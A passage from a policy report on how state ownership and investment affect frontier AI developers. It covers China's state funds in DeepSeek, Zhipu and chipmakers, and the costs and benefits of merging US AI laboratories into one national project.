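Advocates on both sides also choose cases that support their position. R Street claims that government ownership "reliably produces stagnation" and cites three European companies, although one of them, Airbus, overtook Boeing. Supporters of state investment often cite TSMC but seldom Vanguard. In the 1984 debate on Inmos, a Labour politician praised it as a "most successful public enterprise". The minister replied by listing the same state board's losses on four other companies, which totalled about £118 million, roughly four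 times the profit on Inmos. A fair test would compare every company a government invested in with similar companies it passed over. China's state chip funds come closer to that than any single case because they backed many companies at once.

All of these companies were behind when the government invested, or soon fell behind. Inmos had to compete in Intel's market, and Intel was trying to catch up with TSMC. A company that is catching up can see what the leader has done, and a committee can judge a plan to repeat it, as Qian and Xu's theory of research funding predicts. The American AI laboratories are in the lead and have nobody to follow. The Manhattan Project, the most famous case of a government working at the frontier, had no shareholders.

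Intel is the closest comparison for a passive 5% stake, and its first 15 months with the government as a shareholder provide little evidence for critics. But Intel received cash, and the government helped it find customers. The AI laboratories would give their shares away, and they already have more customers than they can easily serve.

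## State capital and private AI companies in China

The Chinese companies competing with the American laboratories are mostly private. The state holds shares in several of them but has no controlling stake in DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba or ByteDance. Only Huawei's status is disputed. Chinese laboratories therefore provide little evidence of how state ownership affects frontier AI, although the Chinese government has plenty of influence over companies it doesn't own.

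### Who owns the leading developers

Stock market investors own most of Alibaba, and a partnership of its senior managers nominates most of the board. ByteDance, which makes the chatbot Doubao, says outside investors own about 60% of it, and its founders and staff own the rest. Alibaba is also a large investor in its competitors. *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* (Zhang, 2026) notes that Alibaba has reportedly bought stakes in Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, and paid partly in credits for its cloud computing. Microsoft, Google and Nvidia have similar ties to American AI laboratories.

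Huawei says its employees own it through a trade union committee. Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke argued in *Who Owns Huawei?* (2019) that the committee is the real shareholder and the employees have only a contractual claim on profits. Chinese unions answer to an official federation, so on this view Huawei might count as state-owned. Huawei rejects the argument, and the dispute is about who has the right to control the company, since the employees clearly have a right to share in its profits.

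The state has golden shares in parts of ByteDance and Alibaba. In 2021 a company linked to China's internet regulator bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that a similar investor had taken 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary. These subsidiaries run news and video services, so the shares probably matter more for censorship than for AI research.

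| Developer | Main owners | Known state holdings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, with about 67% | Just under 5%, nearly all without votes |
| Zhipu | Founders, technology companies, stock market investors | Minority stakes held by local government funds |
| MiniMax | Founders, technology companies, stock market investors | No controlling stake |
| Moonshot | Founders, Alibaba, venture capital funds | No controlling stake |
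| Alibaba | Stock market investors | 1% of a media subsidiary |
| ByteDance | Outside investors, founders, staff | 1% of its main Chinese subsidiary, with a board seat |
| Huawei | Employees, through a trade union committee | None directly, but the committee's status is disputed |

Zhipu, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019, has a longer record of taking state money than DeepSeek. DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO* reports that two Shanghai state investors put 1 billion yuan into the company in July 2025. That was less than a third of the 3.2 billion yuan Zhipu spent on research that year, according to the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under Zhipu's registered name, Knowledge Atlas Technology.

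Zhipu has since raised far more on the stock market. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a valuation of $7.1 billion, according to Caixin Global (2026), and by mid-June its shares were worth $95 billion. According to the law firm Linklaters (2026), it sold new shares in July for about $4 billion, almost 30 times what the Shanghai investors had put in a year earlier.

State shareholders may have helped Zhipu more by finding it customers. The Exchange Asia's *China’s AI Firm Zhipu Rises On Debut But Trails Hardware Peers* credits its backers, who include local government funds, with helping it win contracts from state-owned enterprises. This fits Zhou, Gao and Zhao's finding that a minority state stake brings Chinese companies resources. But Zhipu took in only 724 million yuan from all its customers in 2025 and lost 4.7 billion yuan.

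### What came of the DeepSeek talks

DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, had paid for everything. When DeepSeek began looking for investors that spring, many people expected the state's semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, to lead the round.

Liang led the funding round instead. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that he put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money, out of roughly 50 billion. The internet company Tencent invested about 10 billion, and the National AI Industry Investment Fund, an offshoot of the Big Fund, invested just under 1 billion. The fund appeared in the company register in July with about 0.28% of the shares, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026).

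The second round raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) in the autumn. State investors supplied about 27% of the money, up from 2% in the first round, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Information. The largest state investors were China Mobile and the brokerage Citic Securities. The AI fund put in another 1 billion yuan. Its stake was 0.3925% after the November 17 change to the register, according to 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026).

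The round valued DeepSeek at 615.5 billion yuan, so the state investors, who supplied 27% of the new money, bought about 4.6% of the company. With the AI fund's earlier shares, state investors own just under 5%. Including partly state-owned chipmakers that also invested, such as SMIC, would raise the figure slightly. OpenAI reportedly offered Washington a stake of the same size, but the Chinese investors paid about $4.4 billion for theirs.

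Hardly any of these shares carry votes. Every outside investor except the AI fund had to invest through partnerships that Liang manages, and 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, confirms that this gave them no say in either round. First-round investors also agreed to hold their shares for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts Liang's direct and indirect holding at 67.4%, just above the two-thirds that Chinese company law requires for the most important decisions. The AI fund can vote its 0.39%. Neither the register nor the press reports mention a veto or a board seat.

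*DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that some state investors stayed out because their own rules forbid them to invest through such partnerships. DeepSeek also vetted its investors, rejected at least one, and refused to negotiate with those who wanted better terms. As the strongest company in the market, DeepSeek could take the state's money without giving the state control, but a weaker company might not have had that choice.

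Zhang argues that the AI fund's purpose is to coordinate DeepSeek with the rest of China's AI industry, particularly its chipmakers. DeepSeek did adapt its V4 models to Huawei's Ascend chips. But it released a preview of V4 in April, three months before the fund appeared in the register, so the shareholding can't have caused this cooperation, unless DeepSeek was trying to attract the fund. American export controls gave DeepSeek a strong reason to support Chinese chips anyway.

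DeepSeek has hired Citic Securities to prepare a listing in Shanghai. China's securities regulator can refuse to register the listing, which will soon give the state more influence over the company than its shareholder votes do.

### How a guidance fund works

A government guidance fund is a pool of public and private money that the state sets up to steer investment into chosen industries. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (2021), by Ngor Luong, Zachary Arnold and Ben Murphy, counted 1,741 of them in early 2020. Together they aimed to raise 11 trillion yuan but had raised 4.76 trillion.

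Suppose a city wants to set up a 1 billion yuan AI fund. Its finance bureau or a company it owns puts in 200 million, and state-owned enterprises, banks and private investors put in the rest. A professional manager, who often works for a state-owned firm, chooses which companies to invest in. Officials can usually reject a choice that doesn't fit the fund's purpose.

In return, the city typically requires the manager to invest some multiple of its contribution locally. If the multiple is 1.5, 300 million yuan must go to companies that are in the city or agree to move there. If the best local companies return 5% a year and the best elsewhere return 15%, the rule lowers the fund's return from 15% to 12%. The rule also encourages cities to duplicate each other's industries. In January 2025 China's central government told local governments to stop setting up funds to lure companies, and to tolerate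 losses on individual investments.

Many Chinese investors, both state and private, also demand the right to sell their shares back if the company hasn't listed by a deadline. An investor who puts in 100 million yuan and is entitled to 8% a year can claim 147 million after five years. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that investors, including state-owned ones, were suing founders personally for such sums. When the state pursues the founder of a failed start-up instead of rescuing the company, it does the reverse of what happens under a soft budget constraint, and it makes it dangerous for founders to attempt anything likely to fail.

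According to Zhang, the National AI Industry Investment Fund got its first 60 billion yuan from the third phase of the Big Fund and can invest in anything from chip design to applications. Its two payments to DeepSeek used about 3% of the 60 billion yuan. China also has a new $138 billion national venture capital guidance fund, and Chan names robots and other physical uses of AI as one of its key targets.

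### Whether the state picks good companies

In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared the companies that Chinese government and private venture funds chose to invest in. In their data, which cover 2000 to 2023, government funds put about $184 billion into some 9,600 AI companies.

Government funds spread their money more widely across the country than private funds did and chose companies that looked weaker beforehand, as measured mainly by the software they had produced. But those companies then grew faster than the ones private funds chose. Private investors tended to invest in a company after the government did, especially when the company looked weak and its home city's government had invested in it directly. A local government may know things about a local company that an investor in Beijing or Shanghai doesn't.

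Less flattering explanations are possible. A company that goes from two software products to four has doubled its output, while one that goes from 20 to 30 has grown by only half, even though it added more products. Private funds may also follow the government because they expect its favorites to get permits and contracts, whether or not their technology is good. The study doesn't show what the companies would have done without government money, and most of them were far from the frontier.

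Strong companies may also avoid the government. In *Investing with the Government* (2024), Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu ran an experiment with Chinese venture capital and private equity firms. The firms rated profiles of possible investors with randomly assigned features, including government ties. They had reason to answer honestly because the organizers would use their answers to match them with real investors.

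On average, the firms preferred investors without government ties. The best-performing firms disliked such ties most, while state-owned firms didn't mind them. Fear of political interference seems to have been the main reason. If start-ups feel the same way, government funds would end up with weaker-looking companies even if they tried to pick the best. DeepSeek's terms fit this pattern, since it accepted state money but kept the state out of its decisions.

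### Government data

The state can also help an AI company by buying from it. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman tested this in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), a study of Chinese facial recognition companies. A company that supplies software to the police may get access to huge amounts of surveillance video, and can use what it learns from the video to build products for shops and banks.

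Police forces with many cameras have more video to share, so the study compared contracts from those forces with contracts from forces that had few. It measured how much new software each company registered before and after winning its contract. The companies with data-rich contracts later produced substantially more commercial software than those with data-poor contracts. Because both groups had won police contracts, the prestige and income from a contract can't easily explain the difference.

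This is strong evidence that the Chinese state helped one branch of AI, and it did so without buying shares. It is less relevant to language models, because developers train those mainly on text and computer code, much of it from the public internet, and no police force has a comparable advantage there. Government data could matter again for models that control robots or read medical scans.

### The Big Fund

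China's largest experiment with state capital in this industry is in chips, through the Big Fund. The fund began in 2014 with 138.7 billion yuan and added 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, for a total of about $100 billion. The finance ministry, the China Development Bank and other state bodies supplied most of the money. The fund bought minority stakes in dozens of companies, including SMIC, China's main contract chipmaker, and the memory maker YMTC.

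The OECD's *Measuring Distortions in International Markets* (2019) examined 21 large chip companies and found a direct connection between investments by China's government funds and the construction of new plants. By 2022 YMTC was making memory chips about as advanced as any in the world. SMIC was making processors of a generation that TSMC had introduced in 2018. It did so without the most advanced lithography machines, which the Dutch company ASML is not allowed to sell to China.

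The fund also attracted corruption. In July 2022 Chinese investigators announced they were investigating Ding Wenwu, who ran it, and several people at the firm that managed its money. They also investigated Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group that had received state backing and defaulted on its bonds in 2020. In May 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence.

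American critics of government stakes often cite these cases, which show that officials with billions to invest may steal some of the money. The cases don't establish how much the fund lost or whether it spent the rest well.

China fell far short of its target of making 70% of the chips it needed by 2025. The research firm IC Insights estimated that chips made in China met about 17% of the country's demand in 2021, and that foreign companies' Chinese factories made more than half of those chips.

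The results look better in AI chips. Chan told Congress that Chinese suppliers had 41% of their home market in 2025, with Huawei making about half of those sales. Nvidia had at least 90% of the market before 2023, but much of the change happened because the U.S. government stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips in China. A subsidized Chinese industry was ready to take over some of the orders. That is probably the Big Fund's most useful contribution to Chinese AI, though nobody knows how much of the industry would have existed without the fund.

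### The 2020–2022 crackdown

China's actions against its technology companies in 2020 and 2021 also offer evidence of how investors respond to government intervention. In November 2020 regulators blocked what would have been the largest initial public offering in history, by Ant Group, a financial company affiliated with Alibaba. They fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the following April. In July 2021 they opened an investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after its shares began trading in New York. Later that month the government ordered companies that tutored children in school subjects to become nonprofits.

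The tutoring order came closest to expropriation. It took away shareholders' right to profit from the business, although the state took no shares. TAL Education, one of the largest tutoring companies, lost 71% of its value on the day the news broke.

Alibaba's shares fell 8% on the day regulators halted Ant's offering and 13% on the day they announced an antitrust investigation of Alibaba in December 2020. From their peak that October to their low two years later, the shares fell 80%, while the Nasdaq fell 4%. The one-day falls are better evidence of political risk, because over the two years Alibaba also suffered from China's COVID lockdowns, a property slump and new competitors.

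Venture capital and private equity investment in China rose about 60% in 2021, to 1.4 trillion yuan, while the crackdown was at its height, according to the Chinese research firm Zero2IPO. It then fell by 36% in 2022 and by 24% in 2023. The crackdown at first redirected investment more than it reduced it, as investors moved money out of consumer internet companies and into chips and other industries that the government favored. The later falls coincided with lockdowns, higher American interest rates and the retreat of foreign funds, so it is hard to tell how much the crackdown contributed to them.

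The figures for new companies are even more disputed. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that the number of start-ups founded each year had fallen from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023, according to the data provider IT Juzi. Critics pointed out that such a database often includes a company only after it raises money or attracts attention, which can take years, so the counts for recent years are always too low. Official registrations of new companies rose by about 16% in 2023, to 10 million, but that total includes restaurants and shell companies, so it is no better as a measure of ambitious technology start-ups. The number of start-ups founded each year probably did fall, but by far less than the 98% implied by IT Juzi's data.

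Several of China's leading AI start-ups date from these years. MiniMax began around the end of 2021, and Moonshot and DeepSeek began in 2023, when venture funding was at its weakest. DeepSeek didn't need venture funding because High-Flyer had trading profits. High-Flyer had also bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States banned their export to China in October 2022. Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that DeepSeek had never been short of money, and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips.

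DeepSeek's success therefore doesn't show that the crackdown was harmless. A laboratory with a rich owner can ignore frightened investors, but Anthropic and OpenAI have no such owner and need far more money than DeepSeek did in 2023. Also, no one can count the companies people decided not to start.

Alibaba may have lost more from the crackdown than the start-ups did. Its capital spending fell by roughly a third in the year to March 2023, and for the first six months of that period it could still legally buy Nvidia's best chips. Weak demand for cloud computing explains part of the fall, and political pressure may explain some of the rest. If it does, a temporary delay did lasting harm, because Alibaba could not legally buy those chips later.

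By 2026 investors had come back. *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* (Dina, 2026) counts 381 Chinese unicorns, private companies worth at least $1 billion. DeepSeek's investors accepted shares without votes, which they would have been unlikely to do if they expected the state to take the company's profits. The government had worked to reassure investors. Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs, including Liang and Alibaba's founder Jack Ma, in February 2025, and a law protecting private business took effect that May. Investors' fear lasted about three or four years, which is a long time in AI. A 10% slowdown that lasted four years could shorten the United States' lead by almost five months.

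### Limits on leaving

The investors who came back were mostly Chinese. Since January 2025 the US government has banned many American investments in Chinese AI or required investors to report them, and the Chinese government has added its own limits. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Chinese officials had told several AI companies, including Moonshot, to refuse American money unless the government approved it.

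Founders face limits too. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States. The authorities went further with Manus, an AI agent company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. China opened a review and, according to the Financial Times, barred two of the founders from leaving the country. In April 2026 it prohibited the deal and told the companies to undo it.

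Zhang calls these "exit controls" and treats them as one part of a system that also includes subsidies and state investment. The controls help China's position now by keeping people and technology in the country, but they also make successful start-ups worth less because the owners have fewer possible buyers. If a foreign company would pay $2 billion and the best Chinese offer is $1 billion, the ban costs the owners half of their gain, just as a 50% tax would. Ambitious founders may therefore leave China before they have built anything the government could stop them from selling.

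### What state money can buy

Chinese laboratories have been short of both capital and chips, as Chan told Congress in April. State money has helped with capital, but DeepSeek's two funding rounds raised about $23 billion, less than a third of what Anthropic received from its November share sale. State investors supplied only 19% of DeepSeek's total, less than Tencent, the battery maker CATL and Liang himself put in.

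The shortage of chips is harder to fix with money. DeepSeek doubled the target for its second funding round partly because Nvidia's most advanced chips kept getting more expensive in China. If the number of chips reaching the country is fixed, doubling every laboratory's funding mostly doubles the price of chips. Zhipu has reported a shortage of computing power since February 2026. It raised the price of access to its models by 83% and still couldn't meet demand.

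State capital can relieve that shortage only by increasing the supply of Chinese chips, which takes years. Without ASML's best machines, Chinese factories have to pass each wafer through older ones several times, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. Chan cites plans to increase the output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the kind of machine China can't buy, but it is probably years from commercial use.

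So far, the state's money has mattered much more to China's chipmakers than to its AI laboratories. DeepSeek unsettled the American industry in January 2025, a year and a half before the AI fund owned any of it. Chinese models stayed within about four to eight months of the American frontier in 2026 because of private laboratories, efficient engineering and some copying. State investors joined late and on the founders' terms. They haven't visibly slowed DeepSeek, but they bought their first shares less than six months ago.

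## Merging the US laboratories into one national project

In a merger, the federal government would take over OpenAI, Anthropic and their main American rivals and run them as one project. China has left its AI laboratories separate, and the four American proposals would leave the US laboratories separate too. Some supporters of a merger think it is the only way for the US to stay ahead of China.

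### Who wants a single project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known early version of this idea in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Its chapter *IV. The Project* predicts that a government project will be under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner calls this mainly a prediction, but he also argues that start-ups can't protect the technology from Chinese spies.

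In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at every mental task. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the security case for a national project and stresses speed and strong oversight.

The latest calls for nationalization have other aims. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose turning the two companies into national laboratories if investors abandon them. They want fewer competing training runs and no pursuit of AGI. Ackerman's October 2026 article, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, bases its case on the danger of AI and the power of its owners. Someone who holds these views could accept slower AI development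 in the United States.

### What pooled computing is worth

The most concrete argument that merging the laboratories would speed up their work is that a single project could use all their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American laboratories were using in December 2025.

| Laboratory | Computing in use (H100-equivalents) | Share of the five |
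|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 10% |

The total is about 6.1 million, or 3.5 times what OpenAI had. These figures are rough, and Google DeepMind's could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

Suppose four laboratories have equal amounts of computing, and each devotes the same share of it to its largest training run. If they merge, the largest run can be four times bigger. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. A fourfold increase is two doublings, so the merged project could immediately do a run that a single laboratory would have reached 10.4 months later. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and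 Ho, 2025) similarly estimates that pooling alone would make the largest project four to five times bigger and bring its growth forward by about a year.

A fourfold increase in computing equals 10.4 months of growth in computing but less than 10.4 months of overall progress, because laboratories also find better training methods. If better methods make the same computing three times as effective each year, they and the growth in computing together amount to a 15-fold improvement a year, and the fourfold increase is worth about six months. That would still roughly double the current American lead over China.

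The gain also happens only once. After the merger, the project's computing would grow no faster than its budget and the supply of chips allowed. If the merger also made research permanently slower, the losses would eventually exceed the gain. As before, the lead shrinks by 12(1 − *s*) months a year if the American pace falls to a fraction *s* of its earlier level and China's pace stays the same.

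| US pace after the merger | Loss per year | Time to use up a 10.4-month gain | Time to use up a 6-month gain | The same, if the merger first halts work for 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 months | 8.7 years | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| 75% | 3 months | 3.5 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 50% | 6 months | 1.7 years | 1 year | 6 months |

Much of the disagreement over a merger is therefore about how long the race will last. Aschenbrenner expects AI to reach a decisive military threshold within a few years, and thinks a lead of months could settle the outcome. On that view, a six-month gain is worth having even if research then slows by a quarter. If the race has no decisive threshold and lasts a decade, a merger that slows research by even 10% is not worth it. Someone who expects a decisive threshold should also want to merge late, since the gain from pooling is available at any time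 but the slowdown begins with the merger.

Pooling compute could become more valuable. Epoch AI finds that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and that lengthening them beyond about nine months stops making sense, a limit they may reach around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and a fourfold jump in compute would equal 13 months of growth.

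### Obstacles to using everyone's chips

A merged project could not use all of this computing for a single training run, at least at first, because the chips are in many places and of several kinds. Google DeepMind trains on Google's own chips, while much of Anthropic's computing comes from chips that Amazon designed. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was spread across separate sites. If frontier models slowed by the same amount, the fourfold increase would shrink to between 1.7 and 2.4 times, or only four to six months of growth in computing. A single giant site would avoid the slowdown, but a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build.

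Taking over the laboratories would not by itself give the government the chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI computing. A government that took over Anthropic would take on its rental contracts and some $900 billion in payments.

Serving customers also takes up a large part of the computing, about half of OpenAI's in 2025, with research using the rest. A project that stopped serving the public could double its research computing, equal to another 5.2 months of growth. But customers pay for much of the expansion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Schneier and Sanders put federal spending on research and development at $200 billion, so Congress would have to raise it by about a third to replace Anthropic's revenue alone.

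Buying the companies would cost far more, since Anthropic and OpenAI together were worth more than $2.3 trillion at their 2026 valuations. Belfield considers outright nationalization very unlikely because the government would have to pay trillions or fight the owners in court.

The government may have a cheaper legal route than buying shares. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the Defense Production Act also lets the president control the distribution of scarce materials and services. If the president directed enough chips to a government project, no private laboratory could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether the president could do this without Congress.

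### Power, permits and shared findings

A national project could also build faster. Berg and Ho calculate that with spending on the scale of the Apollo program, the United States could do a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by the end of 2027, two years ahead of the trend at the time. The run would need 27 million H100-equivalents and 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Large power plants normally take about five years to build, but developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the president could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority.

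Government funding matters less than it did when Berg and Ho wrote in July 2025. They put Apollo-scale spending at $244 billion a year, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. The government could still help with permits and power lines, but it can do that for private companies too.

American laboratories keep their best methods secret, so each spends time rediscovering what the others know. Combining their knowledge would give the project an immediate boost, probably a small one, since the leading models are close in ability and researchers often change employers. The project would also have a lasting advantage because four teams would no longer run the same failed experiment. Avoiding this duplication could matter more than the chips because the saving would recur every year, though no source here estimates how much of the laboratories' research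 is duplicated.

### Protection against theft

RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, rates the security of AI laboratories on a five-level scale. The top two levels protect against determined foreign governments. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached even the third, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, RAND found that companies may be unable to protect their models from a determined state without government help.

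The most valuable target is a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Whoever copies them has the model. Suppose the United States leads by six months, but there is a 30% chance at any given time that China has stolen the newest model. The effective lead is then 4.2 months on average. If a national project cut that chance to 10%, the lead would be 5.4 months. The gain of 1.2 months is as large as the loss from one year of a 10% slowdown, so better security is worth some delay but not a permanently slower project. (This exaggerates the harm from theft, because China would still need chips to run the model and skill to build the next one.)

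*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives reasons to doubt that a merger would reduce theft overall. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get help from the intelligence agencies. But it would also attract more determined attacks, perhaps before its defenses were ready, and a very large project would have more buildings and employees to watch. One successful spy could get the findings of every laboratory. The government could instead require strong security at each company and help to provide it.

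Distillation does not require a break-in, so better security would not stop it. A project that kept its models from the public would leave Chinese developers much less to copy, but it would also give up the revenue from public use.

### Rivalry, clearances and pay

A merger would remove the competitors that American laboratories worry about most. Anthropic and OpenAI are close rivals, while the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind. Forethought says a merger might slow the United States by reducing innovation and adding bureaucracy, among other reasons, but notes that teams inside one project could still compete. A single management would also tend to back fewer approaches, as Qian and Xu's theory of research funding predicts.

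Some of the delay would be deliberate. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a centralized project to have a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or stop the training of new models, and checkpoints at which staff must show it is safe to continue. These are sensible precautions for a project that might build something dangerous, but each would take time.

The rules on who can work there could do more damage. Belfield describes how many secure government sites protect themselves against foreign governments. Staff must be citizens with no close relatives in hostile countries. They answer questions about their finances, drug use and sex lives, and may need permission to attend a conference abroad. They work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones, and often without ordinary office software such as Slack. Belfield expects such rules to severely hurt recruitment, retention and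 the speed of research.

American AI depends heavily on people from other countries. According to *AI Talent Concentration*, 38% of the top AI researchers working in the United States come from China, 25% from other foreign countries and 37% from the United States. These figures are from 2022 and are based on where researchers took their first degree, a rough guide to where they were born. Lawfare reports that about 70% of college-educated technology workers in Silicon Valley were born abroad. When Meta named the first 11 researchers of its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, all were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

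Many of these people have become citizens and would not have to leave. Suppose the rules excluded a third of the researchers. If research slowed in proportion, the United States would lose four months of its lead a year, and a six-month gain from pooling would be gone in 18 months. If research slowed only half as much, because computing power matters more than staff numbers, the gain would last three years.

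Some of those excluded might go to work in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that leading Chinese-born AI researchers in the United States mostly stay, but that a larger share of talented researchers now seem to remain in China from the start. Chinese companies now offer work at the frontier, which they rarely did ten years ago. Yao Shunyu, for example, left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at Tencent (KrASIA, *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*).

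Supporters of a merger can reply that only the core team, which Aschenbrenner puts at a few hundred people, would need full clearance. The government can also make exceptions, as it did for Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that built the first nuclear reactor in 1942.

Pay is another reason to leave. Schneier and Sanders would bring salaries into line with the civil service, where the regular scale ends just below $200,000 a year, and let anyone who objects leave. Researchers at the AI laboratories also own shares, and some of their holdings are worth many times that amount. To keep its staff, the project could hire them through a contractor, as most of the Energy Department's laboratories do, but it would still need to offer something in place of the shares.

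### The Manhattan Project as a precedent

The program that built the atomic bomb shows that an American government can run a huge technical project quickly. The first test came about three and a half years after the decision, in December 1941, to make an all-out effort. But the government was slow to start. *Situational Awareness* recounts that Fermi waited months for only $6,000 to fund his early research, and that for much of 1941 US officials ignored a British finding that a bomb was feasible. The physicist Leo Szilard thought official slowness had delayed the project by at least a year.

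At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP, which Berg and Ho convert to about $122 billion a year today. That is less than a fifth of what the four technology companies planned to spend in 2026. Private investors were not paying for a bomb in 1941, so nearly every dollar the government spent added to the total, whereas a government takeover of AI would mostly replace private money.

The government owned the Manhattan Project's plants but hired companies to build and run them, rather than nationalizing an industry. DuPont built the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants in Tennessee, and the University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos. There were no existing bomb makers to merge, so the project had no working research programs to disrupt.

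Scientists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and by 1941 they had good reason to think a bomb would work. The Manhattan Project mostly had to solve very hard engineering problems, which makes it a better precedent for scaling up known AI designs than for finding new training methods.

The Manhattan Project is good evidence that a single owner can try several approaches. It pursued three ways of enriching uranium as well as the plutonium route, and when one design for a plutonium bomb failed in 1944, it turned to another. It could afford this because the government put almost no limit on its budget, whereas a peacetime AI project would have to defend its failed experiments to Congress.

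The project also had no close rival. By 1942 Germany had given up on building a bomb during the war, though the Americans didn't know that until late 1944. The United States therefore kept its lead despite a year's delay, so the project is a poor test of whether a state laboratory can stay ahead of a competitor that is only a few months behind. The project didn't keep its secrets either. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

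### Designs short of a merger

The B-29 bomber provides a different wartime model. *Situational Awareness* notes that it cost more than the atomic bomb and that Boeing built it in partnership with the military. Aschenbrenner thinks the national AI project he describes could be organized similarly, through a joint venture or defense contracts instead of literal nationalization.

"Soft nationalization" is a still looser arrangement, in which the government adds controls over private laboratories one at a time as its security concerns grow. It might station inspectors in a laboratory, require approval for large training runs, restrict who the laboratory can sell to, and eventually appoint directors. The companies keep their shareholders, revenue and rivals, which weakens most of the reasons to expect a slowdown. But the United States loses most of the benefit of pooling chips, and the delays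 from each new control could add up even if each looks small on its own.

The Trump administration has chosen a milder approach that merges no companies. It began the Genesis Mission with an executive order in November 2025, and Tom's Hardware reports that the White House compared the project's scale to that of the Manhattan Project. Fortune (2025) reports that the order told the Energy Department and its laboratories to put the nation's scientific data on one platform, and invited companies to apply their AI to it.

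The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* proposes copying the 2020 program that sped up COVID-19 vaccines, after a forecasting exercise concluded that a new Manhattan Project was not feasible. Warp Speed backed several competing vaccine makers and ordered doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. For AI, the government could promise to buy a model that met a difficult standard, or guarantee power supplies to several laboratories at once. Either approach would preserve competition. But unlike the vaccine makers, which needed a guaranteed buyer, AI laboratories already have more demand than they can serve.

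Belfield's proposal, the most detailed, is a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies, modeled on the program that developed the F-35 fighter. Allies would share the cost and contribute what the United States lacks, such as chipmaking in Taiwan and lithography machines from the Netherlands. The partners would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build one secure site in the United States, and train a single frontier model there as a pilot. If that worked, they would build a larger site and only later bring in the remaining private projects.

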